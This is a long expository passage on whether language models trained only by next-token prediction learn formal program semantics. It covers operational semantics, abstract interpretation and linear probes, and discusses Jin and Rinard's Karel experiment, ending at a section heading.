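# Whether language models trained only on next-token prediction learn the formal semantics of programs

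## Programs, program states and what a language model is trained to do

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Many language models learn from program code as well as prose, and some learn from code alone. They can write working programs, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model may have learned only what program text tends to look like, or it may also carry out internally a version of what a computer does when it runs the program. Stating the second possibility precisely requires an account of what the model computes, from machine learning, and an account of what a program means, from the theory of programming languages.

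### Next-token prediction

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single symbol, and in a small artificial language it may be a whole command. The vocabulary is the finite list of possible tokens. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model outputs a probability $P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ for each candidate next token. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

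Next-token prediction means adjusting those parameters until the tokens that really do come next in the training text receive high probability. For a text of $n$ tokens, training lowers the sum

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \log P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to this sum, and a token given probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum includes only these token terms, so when the text is a program, the sum does not depend on whether the program runs or what it outputs, except to the extent that the text records this.

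After training a model on next-token prediction, companies usually train it further in a stage called post-training, using examples of good answers or rewards for completed tasks. Rewarding code that passes its tests gives the model information about what the code does, so a post-trained model is weaker evidence of what models can learn from next-token prediction alone.

Most of the models in question are decoder-only transformers, a design that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as one of the most widely adopted. The model first uses a table to turn each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, then passes the vectors through $L$ layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier positions into each position's vector, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its output to its input, and the running sum is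 called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives pseudocode for this procedure, whose output has one column per position, with column $t$ holding the probabilities for token $t+1$ given tokens 1 to $t$. To generate text, software picks a token using the probabilities in the last column, appends it and runs the model again.

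A hidden state is the vector a model computes at one token position in one layer. A 20-layer model processing a 50-token program computes 1,000 of them. The engineers who build the model choose how many numbers a hidden state contains, but they do not assign meanings to those numbers. If some pattern among the numbers tracks the value of a variable in the program, training produced that pattern.

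### Syntax, semantics and the program trace

The syntax of a programming language determines which strings of symbols count as programs, and its semantics determines what those programs do. Cousot (2019), in *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation*, distinguishes the character `1` in a program, which is a syntactic object, from the number one, which is a mathematical object. Cousot's grammar allows the string `1 - 1 - 1` to be grouped as (1 − 1) − 1, which is −1, or as 1 − (1 − 1), which is 1, so Cousot adds a convention that selects the first grouping. Different strings can also have the same effect, as `x := x + x` and `x := 2 * x` do.

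A formal semantics is a mathematical rule that assigns a meaning to every program in a language. Small-step operational semantics does this by describing each elementary step of execution. Plotkin, in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, lecture notes from 1981, pairs the commands still to run, $c$, with a store $\sigma$, a record of the current value of each variable. He calls the pair $\langle c, \sigma \rangle$ a configuration. Rules then say which configuration may follow which. His rule for assignment is

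$$\langle v := e,\ \sigma \rangle \to \sigma[m/v] \quad \text{if } e \text{ evaluates to } m \text{ in } \sigma,$$

where $\sigma[m/v]$ is the store $\sigma$ with the value of $v$ changed to $m$ and everything else left alone. A second rule handles sequences: if the command $c_0$ finishes in one step and turns $\sigma$ into $\sigma'$, then $\langle c_0; c_1,\ \sigma \rangle \to \langle c_1,\ \sigma' \rangle$. The rest of the program carries on from the new store.

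Those two rules are enough to run a three-line program that swaps the values of `x` and `y`, using `z` as a spare:

```
z := x
x := y
y := z
```

The program starts with `x` = 3, `y` = −7 and `z` = 0. The first command copies 3 from `x` into `z`. The second copies −7 from `y` into `x`, so `x` and `y` both hold −7 and only `z` holds the old value of `x`. The third copies that value from `z` into `y`.

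| Commands left to run | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| `z := x; x := y; y := z` | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| `x := y; y := z` | 3 | −7 | 3 |
| `y := z` | −7 | −7 | 3 |
| none | −7 | 3 | 3 |

Whoever defines a language's semantics chooses what counts as one step. Plotkin works through the same swap, with letters for the values, and compares his rules with an older style of definition in which an imaginary machine moves symbols between stacks. That machine needs eleven transitions for the swap. Only the three assignments interest Plotkin, so he designs his rules to keep those and drop the rest.

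The program state is everything the next step depends on. In general, that includes which command comes next. In a program with no loops or branches, the position in the program text already determines the next command, so only the variable values need tracking. The program trace is the sequence of program states that one run produces. In this example, the trace is (3, −7, 0), (3, −7, 3), (−7, −7, 3), (−7, 3, 3), with values listed in the order x, y, z.

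A different input gives a different trace. From (1, 2, 0), the same three lines produce (1, 2, 1), then (2, 2, 1), then (2, 1, 1). No single run therefore captures the program's full meaning. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, define a program's meaning as the collection of all its traces, one for each possible input. They point out that this definition also fits how people work with code, since studies of novice programmers link the ability to trace code to the ability to explain it.

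This is a demanding definition. Two numbers can also change places by arithmetic, with no spare variable:

```
x := x + y
y := x - y
x := x - y
```

From x = 3 and y = −7, this program passes through (−4, −7) and (−4, 3) before finishing at (−7, 3). Plotkin's definition of equivalence compares only final stores, and the two programs' final stores match for every input if we ignore `z`. Their traces differ, so they have different meanings under the trace definition. A model could map inputs to outputs correctly without computing anything that resembles the intermediate states.

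A loop can make a program's trace much longer than its text. Plotkin's example computes a factorial. It sets `y` to 1 and then, as long as `x` is not zero, multiplies `y` by `x` and lowers `x` by one. Starting from x = 3, it performs seven assignments and ends with y = 6. The same program would perform 201 assignments starting from x = 100.

### Abstract interpretation

Full program states often contain more detail than a question about the program requires. For example, a programmer who wants to know whether a number can ever fall below zero can ignore its size. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, formalizes this kind of simplification. It replaces each value with a coarser description and runs the program on the descriptions.

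The standard example replaces each integer with its sign, which is negative (−), zero (0) or positive (+), and does arithmetic on those three symbols. The product −7 × 3 becomes (−) × (+), which is (−). Two negatives give a positive, and zero times anything gives zero. For multiplication, the simplification loses no accuracy, because the signs of two integers determine the sign of their product.

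Addition is different because a positive number plus a negative one can be positive, negative or zero, depending on their sizes, which the abstraction discards. Cousot's version therefore also includes descriptions such as "zero or positive" and "unknown sign" for cases where the sign can't be narrowed to one of the three basic ones.

An abstract interpretation is sound if its answer always covers the true one. Write $\gamma(s)$ for the set of integers that a description $s$ covers, so that $\gamma(+)$ is all positive integers and $\gamma(\text{unknown})$ is all integers. A rule $\otimes$ for multiplying descriptions is sound when

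$$a \in \gamma(s) \text{ and } b \in \gamma(t) \quad \text{imply} \quad a \times b \in \gamma(s \otimes t).$$

Sign rules are easy to get wrong. Cousot recounts an early set by Michel Sintzoff that counted zero as positive while keeping the rule that a positive times a negative is negative. Under those rules 0 × (−1) is negative, but the true product is 0, which they class as positive. An answer of "unknown" would have been less informative but sound, which is preferable. A compiler that cannot determine whether an array index is positive keeps the safety check and loses a little speed, whereas a compiler with an unsound rule might delete a check that the program needs.

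The two swap programs show how much detail an abstraction can lose. In the version with the spare variable, the signs of the variables are (+, −, 0), (+, −, +), (−, −, +) and then (−, +, +). Every entry is exact because copying preserves signs. The arithmetic version begins by adding a positive to a negative, which makes the sign of `x` unknown. By the last line neither sign is known, so the result is sound but useless. Cousot's rules even give "unknown" for `x - x` when `x` is positive, because they don't use the fact that both sides are the same variable.

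Abstraction makes program states easier to look for in a language model. Finding the exact value of every variable in a hidden state is difficult. Finding which of three signs a variable has, or a few facts about a robot on a grid, as in Jin and Rinard's experiment, is a modest classification task, and the sequence of correct answers is still a mathematically defined account of what the program does.

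### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they fitted a separate probe to each layer of networks that classify images. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, so that measuring the network does not change it.

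To build a probe for programs, a researcher runs the language model on many programs, saves the hidden states, and labels each one with the property of interest. This might be the sign of `x` after the current command, which an ordinary interpreter can calculate by executing the program. It can also be much more superficial. *LPASS* (2025), a study of models that detect security flaws, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example. The researcher trains the probe to predict the labels from some of the hidden states and measures its accuracy on others.

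Alain and Bengio's probe is linear. For a hidden state $h$ of $d$ numbers and a property with $D$ possible values, it computes

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ is a table of $D \times d$ weights and $b$ is a list of $D$ offsets. Each possible value gets a score, a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus an offset, and the highest score wins. With 1,024 numbers per hidden state and three signs to choose from, the probe has 3,075 parameters. Fitting it is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so a low score is unlikely to be a failure of the fitting.

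A multi-layer probe puts at least one more step in between:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \max(0,\ W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

The inner part computes a list of weighted sums and replaces the negative ones with zero, and the outer part classifies the result. The extra step lets the probe combine features in ways that weighted sums cannot. Suppose one number in a hidden state is +1 or −1 according to the sign of `x`, and another does the same for `y`. A linear probe can read off either sign but not the sign of `x * y`, which depends on whether the two agree, because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates agreement from disagreement. A multi-layer probe can learn to do it, but then the probe has done the multiplication, and the model may never have done it. Jin and Rinard therefore regard probes with more capacity as more prone to false positives, and much of the argument over their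 experiment is about how to rule these out.

A linear probe's accuracy shows how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer contains. A layer computes its output from its input, so it can't add information about the original input to the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio examined, the error of linear probes fell from 99 percent on the input pixels to 31 percent at the last layer they probed, because the layers had rearranged the information in the pixels into a form that a linear classifier could use. Similarly, a program's starting values and the commands so far completely determine its current state, so a hidden state that merely stored them would contain all the information needed to compute it. A linear probe can recover the current state accurately only if most of that computation has already been done.

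A training text could consist of many short entries, each giving starting values for `x`, `y` and `z`, then the final values, then a program that turns one into the other. The entry for the swap would not record that `x` and `y` both held −7 after the second command. The training objective does not require the model to predict such intermediate states, and a model might lower its loss a good deal by learning which commands tend to follow which. Jin and Rinard built their training text this way, with robot commands in place of assignments, and trained a model on it by next-token prediction alone. The question is whether such a model computes the intermediate states anyway.

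## What would count as interpreting a program rather than matching patterns

Researchers debated whether a model can learn meaning from text alone for human languages before they debated it for programs, and the question remains open. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, the first version of their paper, cite a 2022 survey in which 51 percent of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided. Researchers have a better chance of answering the question for programs, because a program's meaning is exactly defined. The best-known argument against learning meaning from text also includes a test case about code.

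### The argument from form

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) use "form" for everything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. For human languages, that something is what the speaker intends to communicate, and understanding an utterance means recovering the intent from the form. A model that learns to predict strings receives only the form, and Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text will supply the other side of the relation.

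"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" uses a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies very well, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which has never come across rope or a coconut, can only send a compliment that used to follow similar messages. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot give a useful answer.

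Bender and Koller's version for code leaves out the speaker and defines the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. This is coarser than Jin and Rinard's definition by traces. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. Their point is that the test is unfair, as they admit, because the training data contains nothing about what execution does.

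Jin and Rinard's programs are in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. Two of the commands are `turnLeft` and `turnRight`. If a training text consisted only of randomly generated Karel programs, swapping these two words throughout would produce an equally likely text, so no one could tell from the text's statistics which command turns the robot left. One record of a run in which a robot facing north ends up facing west after `turnLeft` would remove the ambiguity.

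Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from the unit tests included in code on GitHub. Unit tests are short pieces of code that check whether a function returns the expected output for a given input. Bender and Koller say this would work only if a human developer first equipped the learner to identify and interpret the tests, and they count the result as partial grounding, meaning a partial link to something beyond form.

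Jin and Rinard address this condition in their reply. The input-output examples in their training text are plain tokens, which the model predicts just as it predicts the commands. The developer neither builds in a component that recognizes examples nor specifies that the program after them turns one grid into the other. If the model still learns what the commands do, it didn't need the developer's help.

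That would defeat the condition but not the original argument. Jin and Rinard's training text includes examples with every program, so it records the results of execution far more regularly than scattered unit tests do. The true counterpart of the Java thought experiment would be a model trained on Karel programs with the grids removed. Bender and Koller would be right about that model, at least on the meaning of `turnLeft`.

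### What assertions can and cannot teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill et al., 2021) formalizes the question about unit tests. An assertion states that two expressions have the same value at some point in a program, such as `assert x == 3` after `x = 3`. Programmers usually expect their assertions to be true, so a large body of code contains indirect information about values.

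Merrill and colleagues give their imaginary learner much more than that. It can consult an oracle, which correctly answers any question about whether two expressions are equal. For expressions $e$ and $e'$ in a context $\kappa$, which is the program text around them, the oracle returns

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

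where $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L$ is the value of $e$ in that context in the language $L$. An emulator takes an expression, asks the oracle a finite number of questions and produces a representation of the expression. A separate procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and has to determine whether the expressions are equal there. Merrill and colleagues count a class of languages as learnable in this sense only if one emulator and one comparison procedure succeed for every language in the class, every context and every pair of valid expressions. The representation plays the part of a language model's hidden states.

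Their first theorem is a positive result for strongly transparent languages, in which each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in arithmetic without variables. An emulator for such a language can go through all possible strings, shortest first, and return the position of the first one that the oracle marks as equal to the given expression. That string is `8` for both `2+6` and `4+4`, so the two expressions receive the same representation.

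Variables break strong transparency, because `x` can be 2 in one program and 5 in another. For the negative theorem, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which programs look like this:

```
def leq() -> bool:
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Other programs in the family end with `print(True)`. `n` is an ordinary number that varies from program to program. `M` has the same value throughout a language, but the learner does not know that value, which may be any natural number or infinity. Whether `leq()` equals `True` in a program depends on whether `n` is below `M`.

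Suppose `M` is infinite and the emulator queries the oracle about the programs in which `n` is 3, 10 and 500. The oracle returns "equal" each time. It would return the same results if `M` were 501, so the emulator produces the same representations in both cases. Yet for `n` = 501 the correct answers differ, because `leq()` is true when `M` is infinite and false when `M` is 501. The comparison procedure must therefore be wrong about one of the two languages. With more queries, the same failure occurs at a larger number, so no algorithm can emulate the whole family.

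The proof depends on an infinite set of candidate languages, an unlimited range of programs, a finite number of questions and a standard under which a single error counts as failure. If the learner knows `M`, the task is easy. Merrill and colleagues point out that if `n` has a maximum, the learner can find `M` by binary search, which takes about 20 questions for values of `n` up to a million. They leave a version of the theorem that tolerates errors to future work.

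Jin and Rinard cite this work as an argument that language models cannot ground programs when the text gives only hints of their semantics, and they contrast it with their own results. Their results do not contradict the theorem, however, because the Karel experiment does not meet its assumptions. A Karel grid has 64 squares, each square holds at most ten markers, and the language has five commands. The number of possible program states is enormous but finite, as is the number of ways the commands could act on them. This rules out an unknown constant that no example could reveal. Jin and Rinard also test programs of limited length and measure the share that the model gets right, whereas Merrill and colleagues require perfection.

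Karel commands are arguably closer to the case the positive theorem covers. The state that results from `move` depends on where the robot was, but the rule for getting from the old state to the new one is the same everywhere. If that rule is the value of `move`, the command is strongly transparent. But the theorem describes an ideal procedure with access to an oracle, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the rule. A network is trained on examples that cover a tiny fraction of the possible grids, and it has to apply the same rule on unfamiliar ones. Experiments are needed to show whether next-token prediction produces that behavior, and by what mechanism.

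### Three routes to one answer

"Pattern matching" covers several mechanisms that an experiment needs to tell apart. Take a program that ends with `x` equal to 7:

```
x := 2
y := 5
x := x + y
```

A lookup table can give this answer if it contains the text of the whole program with a 7 next to it. A heuristic, a shortcut that often works, can add up all the numbers that appear in the text. An interpreter updates the program state line by line, reaching `x` = 2, then `x` = 2 and `y` = 5, then `x` = 7 and `y` = 5. Small changes to the program separate the three:

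| Program | Lookup table | Heuristic | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| First line changed to `x := 3` | no entry | 8 | 8 |
| Last line changed to `x := y + y` | no entry | 7 | 10 |

The interpreter is also far more compact than the table, because it needs only five rules and the table needs an entry for every combination of program and grid. Five commands make 9,765,625 programs of ten commands each, and each program can run on any grid.

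Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, relate the lookup table to "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment about a machine that seems intelligent because it has memorized a massive table of inputs and outputs. They review research suggesting that language models memorize passages word for word, learn the statistics of short word sequences and use heuristics, but also form more sophisticated mechanisms. Because one model can contain all of these, they recommend asking which mechanism performs a given task. For example, a model could interpret assignments but rely on heuristics for loops.

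### Five claims

The modest claim that a model produces correct output on programs it has not seen rules out a lookup table of whole programs only if the test programs are really new. In an experiment on the board game Othello, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves and held back every game that began with one opening, about a quarter of all possible games. The model still chose legal moves in those games. But correct output does not rule out heuristics, because the number-adding shortcut would do well on any test in which most programs resemble the first two in the table.

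A probe provides a different kind of evidence if it can decode program states from the model's hidden states. After the program's second line, the number-adding heuristic has a running total of 7, but `x` is still 2. If a model kept only that total, a probe could not recover `x`. Decodable states are therefore evidence against shortcuts that skip the intermediate steps and discard the information the probe would need.

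A probe's success does not rule out the syntactic record hypothesis, under which the hidden states store only the inputs and the program tokens, and the probe learns to execute the program. Beckmann and Queloz consider a related objection. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in the workings of a climate model even if no variable represents them, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. They reply by pointing to the simplicity of the probes that succeed on the Othello model. Li and colleagues needed a two-layer probe to read the board, but Nanda and colleagues later read it almost perfectly with linear probes after relabeling the discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". A linear probe can do little computation, so this result makes it more likely that the model had computed the board state, though it does not show what the model did with it.

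Decoding is stronger evidence when a probe recovers the states of the language's real semantics better than those of an equally simple substitute. Suppose the same text were written in a language where `+` means subtraction. The example program would then end with `x` equal to −3. This state is as easy to calculate from a record of the program as the real one, so a probe that executes the program itself should learn either set of states equally well. If the model has already computed the states under the real rules, the probe should do better on the real ones. Jin and Rinard apply this test to Karel with an alternative semantics that reassigns what the commands do. A clear gap in accuracy is evidence against the syntactic record hypothesis. However, the model could still be recalling states from training instead of computing them, as the retrieval hypothesis holds, and the states might not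 affect its output.

A further claim is that the model uses the states. Beckmann and Queloz take their standard for this from recent philosophical work by Yetman and Williams, who require that a representation play a causal role in producing the behavior and help to explain why the behavior succeeds. Researchers can test for this with a causal intervention, altering the hidden state so that it encodes `x` = 4 instead of `x` = 2 after the second line and checking whether the model's final answer changes from 7 to 9. If it does, the model uses the state to produce its answer. The test does not show where the state came from, because a model might have recalled it, or produced it with one of many narrow shortcuts, and then used it in the normal way.

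The most demanding claim is that the model uses one mechanism across programs, applying the same rule for `+` regardless of the variable names, the numbers and the position of the command. If true, this would rule out a collection of separate shortcuts for the range of programs that the evidence covers. Such a mechanism resembles what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, in which a model stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They cite grokking as a sign that training can produce such a change. In grokking, a network that has long seemed only to memorize its training data abruptly begins to succeed on new data, and its internal complexity usually falls at the same time.

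Evidence for a single mechanism has to come both from inside the network and from tests unlike the training data, such as longer programs or changed language rules. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so even one with a general mechanism may apply every rule correctly and still run out of steps on a long calculation. Failure on long programs therefore does not prove that a model relies on shortcuts for short ones.

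The claims become more demanding in this order, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A model might represent program states accurately and still write poor programs, because executing a program and finding one that meets a specification are different tasks.

### Whether correspondence is enough for meaning

One view is that if experiments established all five claims for a model, that would be enough to show it had learned what programs mean. The formal semantics defines a program's meaning, so a model has that meaning if its internal states correspond to the semantics and it uses those states. Jin and Rinard present their results as support for the view that meaning can be learned from form. Merrill and colleagues, despite their negative theorem, adopt a similar standard. They hold that a system is capable of understanding if its representations have the same structure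 as the underlying meanings, for example by preserving which expressions are equal. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), are similarly open to the possibility that models could understand human language. They think it far from obvious that models of this kind ever could, but they know of no definitive reason why not.

Others hold that no internal correspondence is sufficient without a connection to the world. They often start from the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A person who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese, because every definition leads to more unknown symbols. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out the sceptical argument that, without a connection to the world, a model's representations acquire meaning only when someone outside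 the model interprets them. Bender and Koller similarly argue that neural representations capture aspects of meaning such as similarity but have no interpretation of their own.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the assumption that intelligence requires sufficiently rich internal representations, an assumption shared by researchers who want to give AI systems learned models of the world and those who want to build explicit symbolic ones. It denies that a more expressive representation brings a system any closer to meaning. If that is correct, even proof that a language model contains a single general interpreter would be irrelevant to whether the model grasps meaning.

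Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose reply Beckmann and Queloz discuss, address the objection that a model's internal states have meaning only because an observer interprets them. On one philosophical account, an internal state represents something if a history of selection has given it that function, as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. Training also selects internal states for their effects. If training has shaped a state to track `x`, and the state encodes 4 when `x` is 2, it is wrong by the standard of its own function, whether or not anybody is probing it. This argument requires the states to contribute to the model's success, so it depends on evidence that the model uses them, not just that a probe can decode them.

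The grounding objection is also weaker for Karel than for English. Bender and Koller themselves allow that people can communicate about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. The robot in a Karel program is a symbol on a grid of symbols, so `move` has no physical robot to refer to. Merrill and colleagues similarly argue that in a closed programming environment with no user input, the program text completely determines the program state, while the meaning of an English word such as "that" can depend on things outside the text.

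Many programs represent things in the world, but their formal semantics covers only the computation. If a weather program contains the line `wind_speed := 2 * wind_speed`, the formal semantics specifies only that the number stored under that name doubles. Philosophers could disagree about whether a model that executes this line correctly in every program understands anything about wind. But to learn the formal semantics, the model needs only the rule for the number, and researchers can test for that rule without resolving the disagreement.

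## A model trained on Karel programs, and what probes read from it

Karel is a programming language developed at Stanford in the 1970s, and the university's introductory programming course still uses it. Since 2017, researchers have also used it as a benchmark for program synthesis, the task of finding a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Jin and Rinard took their grammar from that benchmark and kept only the part in which a program is a plain list of commands.

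### The grids and the commands

Each grid has eight rows and eight columns. A square can be empty, contain an obstacle, hold up to ten markers, or hold the robot, which appears as an arrow pointing the way it faces. Five commands act on the grid:

| Command | Effect | When it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | robot advances one square | an obstacle is ahead |
| `turnLeft` | robot turns 90 degrees left | never |
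| `turnRight` | robot turns 90 degrees right | never |
| `putMarker` | adds a marker to the robot's square | ten markers are already there |
| `pickMarker` | removes a marker from the robot's square | no markers are there |

Jin and Rinard removed loops and conditionals from the benchmark's version of Karel. A program of eight commands therefore always takes eight steps, and each command in the text leads to exactly one new program state on a given grid. They could then pair each command token with a state without deciding which pass through a loop the token belongs to.

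Suppose the robot faces east, with an obstacle two squares in front of it and no others nearby. A six-command program would have this effect:

| Command | Position relative to start | Heading | Obstacle ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 east, 0 north | east | no |
| `move` | 1 east, 0 north | east | yes |
| `move` | 1 east, 0 north | east | yes |
| `turnLeft` | 1 east, 0 north | north | no |
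| `move` | 1 east, 1 north | north | no |
| `putMarker` | 1 east, 1 north | north | no |
| `turnRight` | 1 east, 1 north | east | no |

The last three columns make up the abstract state that Jin and Rinard look for in the model. This state omits the markers and the map of the grid, so `putMarker` does not change it.

The three features differ in how hard they are to track. The heading depends only on the starting heading and the turns so far. The position also depends on which moves an obstacle blocked. Filling in the last column after `turnLeft` requires finding the robot's current square on the map and checking the square to its north, because the previous row doesn't show what is there.

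### The training text

Jin and Rinard turn a grid into text row by row, with one token per square. The arrow that represents the robot hides any markers underneath it, and the check for correctness ignores those markers.

Each training example consists of five input-output pairs, called the specification, followed by a program, called the reference program. The program and the five input grids are drawn at random, and each output is the grid that results from running the program on one of the inputs. The squares of the ten grids take up 640 tokens, while the program has only six to ten commands. The text contains no grids from the middle of a run. Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), treats these missing states as latent variables, which help to generate the training text but don't appear in it.

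Five pairs narrow down the possible programs much more than one does. On the grid in the example, the second `move` has no effect, so a program with a single `move` at that point would produce the same output. A second grid without the obstacle would distinguish the two programs. But even five pairs rarely single out one program. In the example, the marker ends up under the robot on every grid, and the output does not show markers there, so a program without `putMarker` would fit the specification just as well. Jin and Rinard count any program that maps all five inputs to their outputs as correct, even if it differs from the reference program.

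The training corpus contains 500,000 such examples, with programs of six to ten commands. It could include all 15,625 possible six-command programs, but at most 5 percent of the about 9.8 million possible ten-command programs. The test specifications come from programs of one to ten commands, some of which are shorter than any in the training text.

Other accounts of the experiment give different figures. The first version, from 2023, used one million programs of one to eight commands, with an average length of 2.5. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), a follow-up with the same kind of task, reports one million programs of five to nine commands, and MIT News reported more than a million puzzles. The figure of 500,000 comes from the version that Jin and Rinard published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, which has the most extensive set of probes and controls.

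### Why intermediate states would help with prediction

Knowing an intermediate state makes the next command easier to predict, a point that Jin and Rinard take up in their follow-up. Let $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$ be the commands so far, and let $s_{i-1}$ be the states that they produce on the five grids. The remaining commands have to turn $s_{i-1}$ into the five outputs. If every command in the reference program was equally likely when the program was drawn, the earlier commands matter only through the states they led to, and an ideal predictor satisfies

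$$P(t_i \mid \text{inputs}, \text{outputs}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) = P(t_i \mid s_{i-1}, \text{outputs}, i).$$

The position $i$ stays on the right-hand side because it affects how many commands are likely to remain. If two programs bring the robot to the same states after four commands, the prediction should be the same for both, even if they share no commands.

This is a reason to expect training to favor a model that tracks states, but tracking isn't necessary. A model could in principle make the same prediction from the inputs and the earlier commands, without forming a separate record of the states. It could also use partial shortcuts. For instance, if the input arrow points east and the output arrow points north, the program needs one more left turn than right turns, plus or minus a multiple of four. A model that follows this rule has to count turns, which amounts to tracking the heading,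 but it doesn't have to track the robot's position.

### The model

Jin and Rinard used the architecture of the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, a transformer that Nijkamp and colleagues designed for program synthesis. They started from random parameters, so the model had no earlier training on English or other programming languages. It also had no post-training. Nothing in the architecture is specific to grids or robots. Whatever the model encodes about `turnLeft` therefore comes from next-token prediction on the Karel text.

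Training ran for 76,000 batches of 32,768 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, or nearly six passes over the corpus. It used the Adam optimizer, a standard method for adjusting parameters, with a learning rate of 0.00005. The rate rose over roughly the first 3,000 batches and then fell linearly. Training took about eight days on one Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, so a university laboratory could repeat the experiment. The model has 700 parameters for every program in the corpus, so it had the capacity to memorize a great deal.

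Jin and Rinard tested the finished model by giving it unseen specifications and having it write a program for each. Its generative accuracy was 92.4 percent. The 2023 model reached 96.4 percent, but on much shorter programs. The finished model could not have scored 92.4 percent on fresh random grids by looking up whole training examples, but it could have used heuristics, so Jin and Rinard also recorded what happened inside it while it wrote.

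### Pairing hidden states with program states

The recording procedure interleaves the language model with an ordinary Karel interpreter. At step $i$, it does three things:

$$h_i = \mathrm{LM}(\text{inputs}, \text{outputs}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$
$$t_i = \text{the most probable next token, given } h_i$$
$$s_i = \mathrm{exec}(t_i, s_{i-1})$$

At each step, the model processes the text so far and computes a hidden state, $h_i$. The software then appends the token with the highest probability (greedy decoding), and the interpreter executes that token on each of the five grids, which start as the inputs, $s_0$. The language model never receives the interpreter's results. Jin and Rinard save the hidden state and the grids' state as a pair, $(h_i, s_i)$, then repeat the process for the next token. The collected pairs form a trace dataset. At regular intervals during training, they build one such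 dataset from the training specifications and another from the test specifications.

The 2023 version discards text that is not a well-formed program but keeps programs that fail their specifications. This is the right choice because a state is correct if it follows from the commands the model wrote, even if those commands were wrong.

Because of the order of the three steps, a probe for the "current" state has to recover the result of a command that is not yet in the text. In the example program, the text contains two `move` commands when the model computes $h_3$. The software then chooses `turnLeft`, and the interpreter turns the robot north. The probe has to output "north" from $h_3$.

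This is possible because greedy decoding involves no chance. The model's last layer determines the scores for the next token, so $h_i$ reflects the high score of `turnLeft` before the token appears. A probe can succeed if the hidden state already encodes the robot's new heading, or if it encodes the old heading and the coming command separately and the probe can combine them.

### Averaging over layers

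Jin and Rinard average the hidden states of all the layers. With $L$ layers, the vector for step $i$ is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_i^{(\ell)},$$

which has 1,024 numbers regardless of how many layers there are. The average keeps the probes small and avoids having to pick a layer, but it has costs. It can't show where in the network a state first becomes readable. It can also blur information that different layers encode in different ways. A linear probe with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ gives the averaged vector the scores

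$$W h_i + b = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( W h_i^{(\ell)} + b \right),$$

so it has to use the same weights for every layer. A linear probe with access to all the layers side by side could choose different weights for each one, and with enough data it would do at least as well. The published scores are therefore more likely to understate than to overstate what a linear probe could read from the whole network.

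A single vector also has to represent five runs at once. In the 2023 version, which tested only the robot's heading, the probe separately predicted one of four directions for each of the five grids in the specification.

### The three probes

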